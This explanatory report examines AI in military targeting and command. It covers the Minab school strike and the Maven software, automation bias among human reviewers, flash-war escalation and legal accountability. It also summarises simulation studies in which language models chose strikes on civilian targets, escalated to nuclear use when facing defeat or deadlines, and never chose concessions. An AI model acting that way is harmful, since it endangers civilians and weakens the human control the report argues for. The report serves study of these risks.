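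The two sides may be describing different things, since a directive states what analysts should do and the officers say what they did. Both accounts could also be true, but of different units or months of the war. Records of when analysts opened and approved each file would settle the question, but the army hasn't published them.

### The school in Minab

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Saturday is a school day there. The fullest public account of how the strike happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report that cites anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

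They describe more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Early figures were higher. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gave 168 students and 14 teachers, Defense One gave 175 deaths in all, and Klare gave over 170. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* noted that figures between 168 and 180 came from the Iranian government and quoted a journalist who said that nobody independent had confirmed them. A later, more detailed count lists 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The three children missing from that count may be pupils whose remains searchers never found.

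The building had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. According to ARY News, the school's own entrance and the wall separating it from the compound date from 2016. A satellite photograph from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database that planners use for targeting. Seven years later the US record still listed the building as a Guards facility. Central Command, which ran the campaign, worked out the strike coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied.

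In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven listed it among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staffs hours in earlier wars, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

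CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had warned users that the information about this target was out of date, and that the users ignored the warnings. This is hard to reconcile with the officials' account, unless the warnings appeared in a different system from the one the planners were watching. If the officials are right, people relied on a warning feature that did not exist, which is a kind of automation bias that the aircraft experiments did not test.

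No one from the military's civilian-harm teams looked at the Minab site either. These teams map schools, homes and clinics around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Their review wasn't mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team from 10 to 1. The officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

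The official findings are still secret. Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, and officials say the work has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that his advisers intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, while members of Congress were drafting legislation to force its release. By 22 November the Pentagon had not named the causes, according to the Russian regional news site 72News, citing The Atlantic.

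In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission held that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the Minab school was a military target. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the findings, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. President Trump had at first blamed Iran for the school strike, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have.

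### Did AI choose the school?

No public evidence shows that AI selected the target. People had classified the building as military and failed to correct the record. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, though it has an interest in saying so.

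The best evidence that AI played a larger role comes from Klare, who wrote in May that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Yet he calls AI's part in the strike unclear. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also leave open whether the software or an officer recommended the site for the first day. Maven's record described the school as a naval headquarters of the Revolutionary Guards, or something close to one, so if Maven did rank it highly, the ranking would have made sense for such a target.

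Whoever proposed the school as a target, later checks did not stop the strike. Suppose five people review a target and each independently misses one error in five. About one error in 3,000 would get past all of them (0.2⁵). But if all five rely on the same mistaken database entry, their reviews are little more useful than one. A recent satellite photograph would have helped more than another approval.

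Defense One argued that Maven had let targeting move faster than people could validate it. The haste before the war seems to have deprived planners of their last chance to check again. But the record had been wrong for about ten years, including seven after an analyst noticed the error. A staff with a month to spare and no AI might also have approved the strike using the same record.

### The case for the software

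People made this kind of mistake long before Maven. In 1999 American planners bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. In August 2021 the US misidentified a target in Kabul and killed 10 civilians in a drone strike. A fair judgement of AI in targeting would compare its errors with those of human staffs, but nobody outside the armed forces has the data to do this.

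Software might also have saved the school. A program could compare the date of each target's record with the newest imagery, look for football pitches and playgrounds, and search the web for schools at the same address. The school in Minab had its own website. No staff could do this by hand for 13,000 targets, but a computer could do it easily, and an officer would need only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how many it had missed.

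The benefit of such a tool depends on how carefully reviewers keep checking. Suppose it removes 40 of the 50 errors among the 1,000 targets in the earlier example. If reviewers still miss a fifth of the remaining errors, 2 get through, compared with 10 without the tool. If they relax and miss 60%, 6 get through. If they assume every unflagged target is correct and stop checking, all 10 get through, the same number as without the tool. Some people at Central Command seem to have relied on such a checker before Maven had one.

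### Making approval real

Reviewers could spend longer on risky targets. With 20 reviewers on duty and 1,000 targets a day, the riskiest hundred could get two hours each and the rest nearly 19 minutes. But it is hard to decide which targets are risky. The record listed the school as a military facility, so a program that sorted by label would have sent it to the fast queue. The sorting has to use facts that don't depend on the label, such as how long ago anyone last examined the site, whether new walls have gone up, and how close the nearest homes are. Buildings suit the slow queue because they will usually still be there hours later. The truck at the port won't be, so the slow queue helps least with mobile targets, which have always been the hardest to check.

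Independent checks would address the weakness at Minab more directly. At least one reviewer should work from a source other than the database entry and answer to someone other than the officer who wants the strike. Reviewers could also record what they think a building is before they see its label, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. These checks take more time and people, so an army with one civilian-harm specialist in a headquarters can't apply them to a thousand targets a day.

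Training probably helps, but a short course could backfire. In Horowitz and Kahn's results, people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice more than those with hardly any, so a morning's introduction to Maven might make some officers more trusting without improving their judgment. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs got people to verify the output themselves, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could make misplaced trust more likely. For the same reason, officers should keep building some target files by hand. A targeting cell would produce less each week, but its officers would maintain the skill that the reviews depend on.

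An army also needs to know whether its reviewers are catching errors. In the example with 50 errors among 1,000 targets, reviewers who catch four-fifths of the errors will refuse at least 40 targets, or 4%. If they refuse almost none, either the software made far fewer than 50 errors or the reviewers have stopped checking, and the army can't tell which from the refusal rate alone.

Testers could plant known errors in the queue, such as a school with a false label, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. With a hundred planted errors, testers could measure a miss rate of 20% to within about eight percentage points. A missile could be fired at a planted target by mistake, so the software would have to remove every planted error before any order left the headquarters, and people would have to check that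 it had.

These measurements are no use if refusing a target damages an officer's career. Someone outside the chain that orders the strikes should collect the results, and superiors should treat a justified refusal as part of the job, not as a delay. This is hard in a headquarters that reports its success as the number of targets struck per day.

The commander decides the pace. At 5,000 targets a day, spending two hours on each of the riskiest 500 would take 1,000 hours, more than twice what 20 reviewers have. Reordering the queue can't fix that, but the commander can add reviewers, accept more mistakes or strike fewer targets. A joint commander who never sees most of the targets still commands in a real sense if he makes that choice knowingly, sets a daily limit his reviewers can handle, and lets the remaining proposals wait.

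## Would machine commanders escalate wars?

A commander who limits his own force's daily strikes still can't control how the enemy responds. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of violence in a conflict, or a change in its kind, and software could cause it in two ways. A model might choose a more violent option than a person would. Or two automated systems, each following sensible rules, might react to each other so fast that a small incident becomes a battle before anyone can intervene. Researchers have run many simulations of the first case but hardly any of the second.

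### The early simulations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, invented eight countries and had one language model play all of them. Each country chose actions for 14 turns, from a list that ran from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, ten times in each of three situations, and scored every action by its severity. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write that most models in this study escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases these ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

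For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a US–China crisis game, without nuclear options, for 214 national-security experts who played in teams, and then asked language models to play the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on a good deal, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices. They were also poor at imitating particular people. Their choices barely changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

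Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. But in 2025 Drinkall adapted Rivera's software to test whether models would choose to strike civilians. One model again played every country, this time six unnamed countries in an air-war crisis lasting 14 turns. He ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 30 times each. Llama 3.1 chose at least one strike on a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about two-thirds of its runs. GPT-4o did so in about a third, and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth.

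The choices also became more harmful as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each civilian target, and each target with both civilian and military uses, an expected death toll based on past attacks. The average expected toll rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A short test might therefore miss behaviour that appears in the second week of a campaign.

Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 strikes on civilians per run and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9, far fewer than a program choosing at random would have picked. Such strikes made up 5 of the 30 actions on the list, so if every country took three actions a turn, or 252 per run, a random program would have picked about 42. But doing better than chance is a low standard, since a staff officer who proposed bombing a refugee camp even once would probably lose his post. Half of the actions on the list were strikes of some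 kind, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the best-known study of newer models, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. In 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

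In 95% of the games, at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons, and 76% escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Eight of the available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The 95% figure is a share of games, not of decisions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an online forum, notes that even the most aggressive model chose battlefield nuclear weapons or worse in at most 11% of its actions. The two figures are compatible. An average game had about 31 actions, and if each had a 10% chance of being nuclear, 96% of games would contain at least one nuclear action. The share of games is more useful for judging a machine commander, because one nuclear strike would transform a war.

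Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without one, it used battlefield nuclear weapons in 1 of the 6 times it played a side and lost every game against another model. In crises with a fixed last turn, it used them all 8 times and won 75% of its games. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a broad nuclear campaign on the last. The samples are small, and the deadlines belonged to particular crises, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. Still, a tester who had tried GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines might have judged it too timid.

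Payne suspects the cause is training on people's ratings, which tend to reward restraint. He thinks this training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for violence rather than an outright prohibition, so the prospect of certain defeat could still lead it to use violence. The results fit this explanation, but Payne had no access to OpenAI's training data and calls it a hypothesis.

### What the rules rewarded

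Payne's rules favoured violence, because the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory. The gain was proportional to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Heavy fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths didn't affect who won. A model that used nuclear weapons may therefore have been playing the game well. This limits what we can conclude from the study about models' general tendencies, but the result still matters to a headquarters, where someone might also give software a badly stated goal.

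The accidents also biased the games towards violence. To imitate the confusion of war, the program gave nuclear-level actions a 5–15% chance of being replaced with one that was one to three steps more severe, but never with a milder one. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, and the forum critique stresses that accidents caused two of them. GPT-5.2 had chosen severe actions short of total war in both. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose total war, and it did so once.

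The critique is right that those two wars are weak evidence of what GPT-5.2 would choose. But there is a case for including only accidents that escalate the conflict. If a missile fails to launch, the enemy may never know, but they would probably notice one launched by mistake. Even rare faults become likely over a long crisis. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 20 such actions is 88%.

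The briefings may also have influenced how the models behaved. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that different models behaved very differently with the same briefing. That is good evidence that the models differ, but the briefings could still have made all of them more aggressive.

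Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models produce data about language models, not about the people who would run a nuclear crisis. This is a serious objection to using such games to forecast human wars, but it has less force here because the question is what a model would do in command.

Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use their weapons. Much less has been published about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. A model trained on these texts would learn far more about making threats than about backing down. They consider this explanation plausible but have not tested it. Researchers could do so by training otherwise identical models with and without additional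 writing on restraint.

### The same models, asked differently

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models nuclear questions, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises, and varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

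The models looked much more restrained than in Payne's games. Each chose nuclear use in under 2% of its crisis answers, and Claude never did. But nuclear threats were common, making up 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. The models were also hard to rank by aggression, since Gemini chose both "no escalation" (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%) more often than any other model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. The length of Payne's games can't fully explain it either. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 turns would use them in about 28% of games, but GPT-5.2 used them in 64% of the times it played a side. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the set-up, which included an opponent who retaliated, rules that rewarded the harsher move and, in many games, a deadline. An army that wants to know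 how a model would behave should therefore test it under conditions close to those in which it will be used.

The models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent and DeepSeek the least. Consistency helps testers predict what a model will do, but Gemini's answers show that a consistent model is not necessarily restrained.

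The share of nuclear threats and nuclear use also varied with the country the model advised, averaging 31% across models for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Some answers for China, for example, cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option changed the share less, by at most about 8 percentage points.

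A model's decision can depend on the language of the prompt, which is hard to justify. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compared the same decisions in several languages, including English and Japanese, with 30 runs of each. When the two sides were evenly balanced, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in either language when its side was level or ahead, but when its side was desperate, it launched in 90% of the English runs and 43% of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3 Flash's launch rate did not fall in the same way in Japanese. An allied headquarters that works in several languages could therefore get different advice from the same model depending on the language an officer used.

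Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both became far more dangerous when they were about to lose, although the tests were very different. Human leaders may do so too, and we can't tell from these studies whether the models are worse. Of all these experiments, only the 2024 US–China game compared models with people. Jensen and colleagues want to collect experts' answers to their questions, but they expect the experts to disagree sharply. Four of the seven people who wrote their study work for Scale AI, though the findings don't make the company's planning agents look good.

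### Advice and authority

None of the models in these studies could hurt anyone. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* quotes Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher, who suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. If so, that is a reason to expect similar behaviour from a model with real weapons. But a model may also behave differently when it treats a scenario as a game, so the tests could make it look more or less dangerous than it is. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by making the test resemble ordinary headquarters work, with real message formats and uneventful days.

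The effect of a model's tendency to escalate depends on whether the model can act or only advise. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time in some crisis. If it has the authority to act and faces ten similar decisions, there is an 89% chance it makes the threat at least once. If it only advises, a general can reject the advice each time. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

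Advice can still push people towards violence. If an officer who already favours the threat asks the model five times, there is a 67% chance that at least one answer will support him. He can then show the general only that answer. Logging every question and answer, and showing the general all of them, would make this harder. A model can also shape a decision by including a nuclear threat among the three options it offers in every crisis, until such a threat seems normal.

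When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample of crisis questions, the models did so 19% of the time, usually proposing a mix of options instead, such as talks with a threat held in reserve. Staffs that ask a model to pick from a short list may get harsher or milder advice than the model would give if it could write its own answer.

### Flash wars

The second route to escalation is speed, and it doesn't require an aggressive model. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems start or widen faster than people can control. He again draws an analogy with financial markets.

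On 6 May 2010 a large investor used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the US stock market. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Their trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The futures price stopped falling after the exchange automatically halted trading in the contracts for five seconds.

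US regulators gave this account, and experts still argue about how much each cause contributed. The lesson for headquarters is that programs can together produce a crash none of their owners wanted, even if each program does what its owner asked.

Suppose a ceasefire holds at the port while diplomats talk. Both sides let software steer robot boats, operate radars, jam signals and return fire in self-defence.

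| Time | Event | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An attacking robot boat loses its steering and drifts over the ceasefire line. | none: a fault |
| 10 seconds | The defenders' software switches on a missile-guidance radar. | track anything that crosses the line |
| 15 seconds | The attackers' software jams the radar and moves armed drones forward. | protect crewed ships from missile radars |
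| 40 seconds | The defenders' software fires a missile at the robot boat. | treat jamming and approaching drones as an attack |
| 45 seconds | The attackers' software fires at the launcher, because the missile might hit a minehunter behind the boat. | return fire when sailors are in danger |
| 2 minutes | The defenders' software fires its other missiles at the minehunters before it loses the launchers. | use weapons that the enemy is about to destroy |
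| 4 minutes | A duty officer reaches his colonel by telephone. | none: human reaction |

An officer reviewing any one of these rules might have approved it. Neither side could have tested the rules together, because each kept its own rules secret. Both sides gave software permission to move boats, run radars and defend sailors, but not to start a war. This is why the small permissions that accumulate in a headquarters matter so much for escalation.

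A conflict escalates when each response is stronger than the last, and speed determines how quickly this happens. If each response is 20% stronger than the action before it, the twentieth is 38 times as strong as the original action (1.2²⁰). If people take half an hour over each response, this takes ten hours, which gives them time to call the other side. If software takes five seconds, the same escalation takes 100 seconds. But if each response is 20% weaker than the last, the twentieth is only about 1% as strong as the original action, and faster software ends the incident sooner.

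An armed force could therefore program its software to respond to each attack with a weaker one. But each side has to estimate how strong the other's attack was. If both respond with 90% of the force they think the other used, and both overestimate that force by 30%, each response is 17% stronger than the last, and after 20 responses the attacks are 23 times as strong as the first. Jamming makes overestimates more likely, because software that can't detect the enemy has to rely on assumptions.

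Even without a regulator to halt both sides, each side can put a stop in its own software. At the port, the attackers could let their software shoot down incoming missiles without limit but require an officer's approval to fire at a launcher. This would have stopped the exchange at 45 seconds but put the minehunter at greater risk. That risk is probably acceptable during a ceasefire, but not in the middle of a battle, when the launcher is certain to fire again. The commander would have to change the rule as the political situation changed, and an enemy who learned it could attack in the minutes before the officer answered.

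### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attempt to play out such a crisis, a wargame by RAND, a US policy research organisation. People played the governments in a future Pacific crisis where both sides' forces relied heavily on AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

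The players also switched their systems to more or less autonomous settings to signal how committed they were, much as a government might put its forces on alert. This is dangerous because the setting that signals the most resolve also leaves the least time to correct a mistake. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. A captain might turn a ship away slowly to offer the other side a way out, and software that measures only range and speed could miss it.

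This was one game, and people decided how the imagined machines would behave. It shows how experts thought a crisis might unfold, but it can't be used to estimate how often real systems would set off a spiral. Since 2020, language models have also made it possible for machines to read both diplomatic notes and radar tracks. Researchers could now test whether these models interpret restraint correctly. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended crises encouraged its opponents to push harder, which suggests that they understood it and took advantage.

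### Could machines prevent a war?

Fear, fatigue and bad information have caused escalation too, and software might reduce all three. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* treats information as central to deterrence and notes that rational calculation can fail when people's beliefs distort their expectations or biases distort how they weigh evidence. In the port example, better software might have compared the boat's path with earlier steering failures and classed the movement as a fault. The attackers' software could also have told the defenders within a second that the boat was out of control. The defenders would need some reason to believe the message, since an attacker could send the same one falsely, but they could wait a few seconds longer if the boat was the only thing moving.

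Machines also don't fear for their lives. Sailors may fire because they fear they are about to be killed, and the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that the ship's combat system had identified correctly. Commanders could order an unmanned ship to hold fire until it is hit. Governments may also find the loss of such a ship easier to accept. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

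The same fact could make the first shot more likely, though, because a government that expects no retaliation for destroying a drone has less reason to hold back. RAND's game gave some support to this worry, suggesting that crewed ships and aircraft may deter an enemy better than unmanned ones, presumably because attacking a crewed vessel or plane is more serious.

It is easier to restrain a model by limiting its permissions than by training it. Training may make a model reluctant to escalate, but GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that this reluctance can fail. If the surrounding software has no function for sending a launch order, the model can't send one however it reasons. This works well for a few severe actions that people can list in advance, but it wouldn't have stopped the exchange at the port, where every early step was minor.

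Software can also check plans for danger before anyone acts on them. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*, by Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, describes a simulation of decision-makers who can misperceive each other and act irrationally. It flags strategies with a higher risk of escalation than planners would expect, rather than searching for good ones. ROMANCER is a prototype, so nobody knows how reliable its warnings would be, but a tool like it would add little time to deliberate planning. A staff at the port could have used one to test the two navies' likely rules against each other before the ceasefire began.

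### Nuclear command

Nuclear command is the hardest case because time is so short and a mistake could kill millions. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast may take less than 15. Officers have to detect the launch, judge whether it is real and reach the head of government, who might then have only a few minutes to decide. This time pressure makes automation attractive, though most nuclear-armed states say people will keep the decision to use the weapons.

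Warning systems have been wrong several times. In November 1979 American computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded an exercise scenario into the live system. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles because sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off their sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles.

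Petrov was right to look beyond the sensors. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. The difference comes entirely from the estimated chance of attack, which depends on a political judgement about the enemy's intentions. A program could do this arithmetic faster than any officer, but someone would still have to supply that estimate, and it would be least reliable in a crisis, when it mattered most.

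A second, independent warning network would help more than a faster decision. If ground radars detect nothing where satellites indicate missiles, the alarm is probably false. AI could help by comparing the sources and explaining any discrepancy, without having any part in the order to launch.

AI can also make nuclear powers more nervous without controlling any nuclear weapons. Edward Geist, the RAND researcher who later led the work on ROMANCER, warned in a World Economic Forum article (2018) that a system able to find everything might convince a country that an enemy could destroy its nuclear forces in one strike. Its leaders might then fear that any hesitation would mean defeat, even if they believed only that the system might work.

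Software for conventional operations could create the same fear by accident. Some radars, satellites and command bunkers serve both ordinary and nuclear forces. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that is part of Russia's missile-warning network. A program that ranks targets by their value to air defence might put such a radar high on its list. The country that lost it could read the strike as preparation for a nuclear attack. A commander can prevent this fairly easily by placing these sites on a list that the software may not alter and requiring political approval to attack any of them.

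The Soviet Union went furthest towards automating retaliation, with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and engineers. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership could switch it on in a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for lost contact with the military leadership. If it found both, authority to launch passed to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

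In some accounts, Perimeter could launch without human help. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered such a version but kept the officers in the bunker. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Russia has not shown outsiders how it works today, so they cannot say with confidence what role people now play or whether it uses any modern AI.

Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who knows that his forces will retaliate even if he dies can wait to see whether an alarm is false. But this benefit depends on the system not launching when there has been no attack, and a severe accident combined with a communications failure could look like one. The officers in the bunker were the safeguard against such a mistake. A language model in their place would have to decide with its country apparently destroyed and no time left. Claude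 Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons most readily under similar conditions.

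## Who answers for a machine's orders, and what limits exist?

If software fires a missile by mistake, no court can put the software on trial. The laws of war place duties on people and states, and the governments that wrote them assumed a person would give every order.

### What the law asks of commanders

Command responsibility is the legal rule that commanders can be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, makes a superior responsible for a subordinate's breach if the superior knew about it, or had information that should have alerted him, and didn't take all feasible steps to prevent or punish it. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure their troops know the law, to prevent breaches and to discipline offenders. Article 28 of the 1998 Rome Statute, which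 created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a similar rule for commanders who knew, or should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing crimes and who failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian, or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

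The United States and Israel have ratified neither the Protocol nor the ICC's founding treaty, while China and Russia have joined only the Protocol. Many of the Protocol's rules bind every state as customary law, and the US military accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In practice, the countries with the most command software would still mostly judge their own officers.

### One strike on the ice plant

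Suppose the joint commander at the port lets software order strikes on launchers without anyone's approval. On the sixth night, the software rates a truck beside the ice plant 80% likely to be a launcher and orders a drone crew to hit it. The truck is collecting ice, and the strike kills 12 workers. A drone had filmed them arriving an hour earlier, but nobody checked the video. The strike is unlawful because checking the video was a feasible precaution.

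Command responsibility is a poor basis for holding the commander to account because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Software can't commit a crime under the law. The drone crew are subordinates, but they probably committed no crime because they believed they were attacking a launcher.

Prosecutors could instead charge the commander himself with attacking civilians, but they would have to prove his state of mind. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and ICC judges held in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, that knowingly running a risk is not enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003. That tribunal might therefore have convicted a commander who had read that the software often mistook lorries for launchers and used it in a town anyway, while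 the ICC might have acquitted him.

A prosecutor could also argue that a commander who knows the software's error rate knows that some strikes will hit the wrong target. If the software strikes at 80% confidence and its estimates are accurate, about 10 of every 50 strikes will hit the wrong truck. The commander doesn't know which ones, but he can be almost certain that some will. Under the Rome Statute, a person has knowledge of a result if he is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". No court has decided whether that covers a predictable error rate. If it does, commanders would have a reason not to ask for the rate. The "should have known" standard would remove that reason, but it belongs to command responsibility, which doesn't apply here.

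A court martial has more options, since it can try an officer for dereliction of duty without proof that he meant to kill civilians. The army can also dismiss him.

The operators are in a stronger legal position. Under the Rome Statute, an order to commit a war crime excuses a soldier only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he didn't know it was unlawful, and it wasn't obviously unlawful. A set of coordinates labelled "launcher" would not look unlawful. An officer who approved the strike after a 20-second look might face a charge of negligence. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because he takes the blame for a system he had little control over.

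A developer who knowingly hid a fault could face criminal charges at home, but an honest design error is unlikely to be a crime. Victims would also struggle to sue. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's combat system. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 (*Koohi v. United States*), partly because it found that neither the government nor the companies owed a duty of care to people the military targeted in combat.

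The state is the party most clearly responsible. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do, without proof of what any officer intended. Obtaining compensation is harder, since the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The payment helped the families but gave no individual officer a reason to be more careful.

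### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines whose behaviour nobody could predict or control. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers for behaviour they couldn't foresee, or commanders for choices they didn't control, and that a machine can't be meaningfully punished. Since a just war requires someone to answer for deaths, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

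The usual view is that whoever fields a system remains responsible for it. A commander answers for firing a shell even though he can't steer it after it leaves the gun. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts specific types of weapons, adopted the principle that accountability cannot pass to machines.

Identifying the right person to answer for a machine's orders doesn't establish the intent that a war crimes court requires. This gap between responsibility and criminal liability existed before AI. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after its crew mistook the building for another. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime, because it found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

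Software would probably widen the gap. At Kunduz, investigators could question the people who chose the building. If software had chosen it, they would find many people who had each contributed a little, perhaps without doing anything seriously wrong. These might include the engineer who labelled the training pictures, the officer who set the confidence threshold and the official who cut the staff that used to check for civilians.

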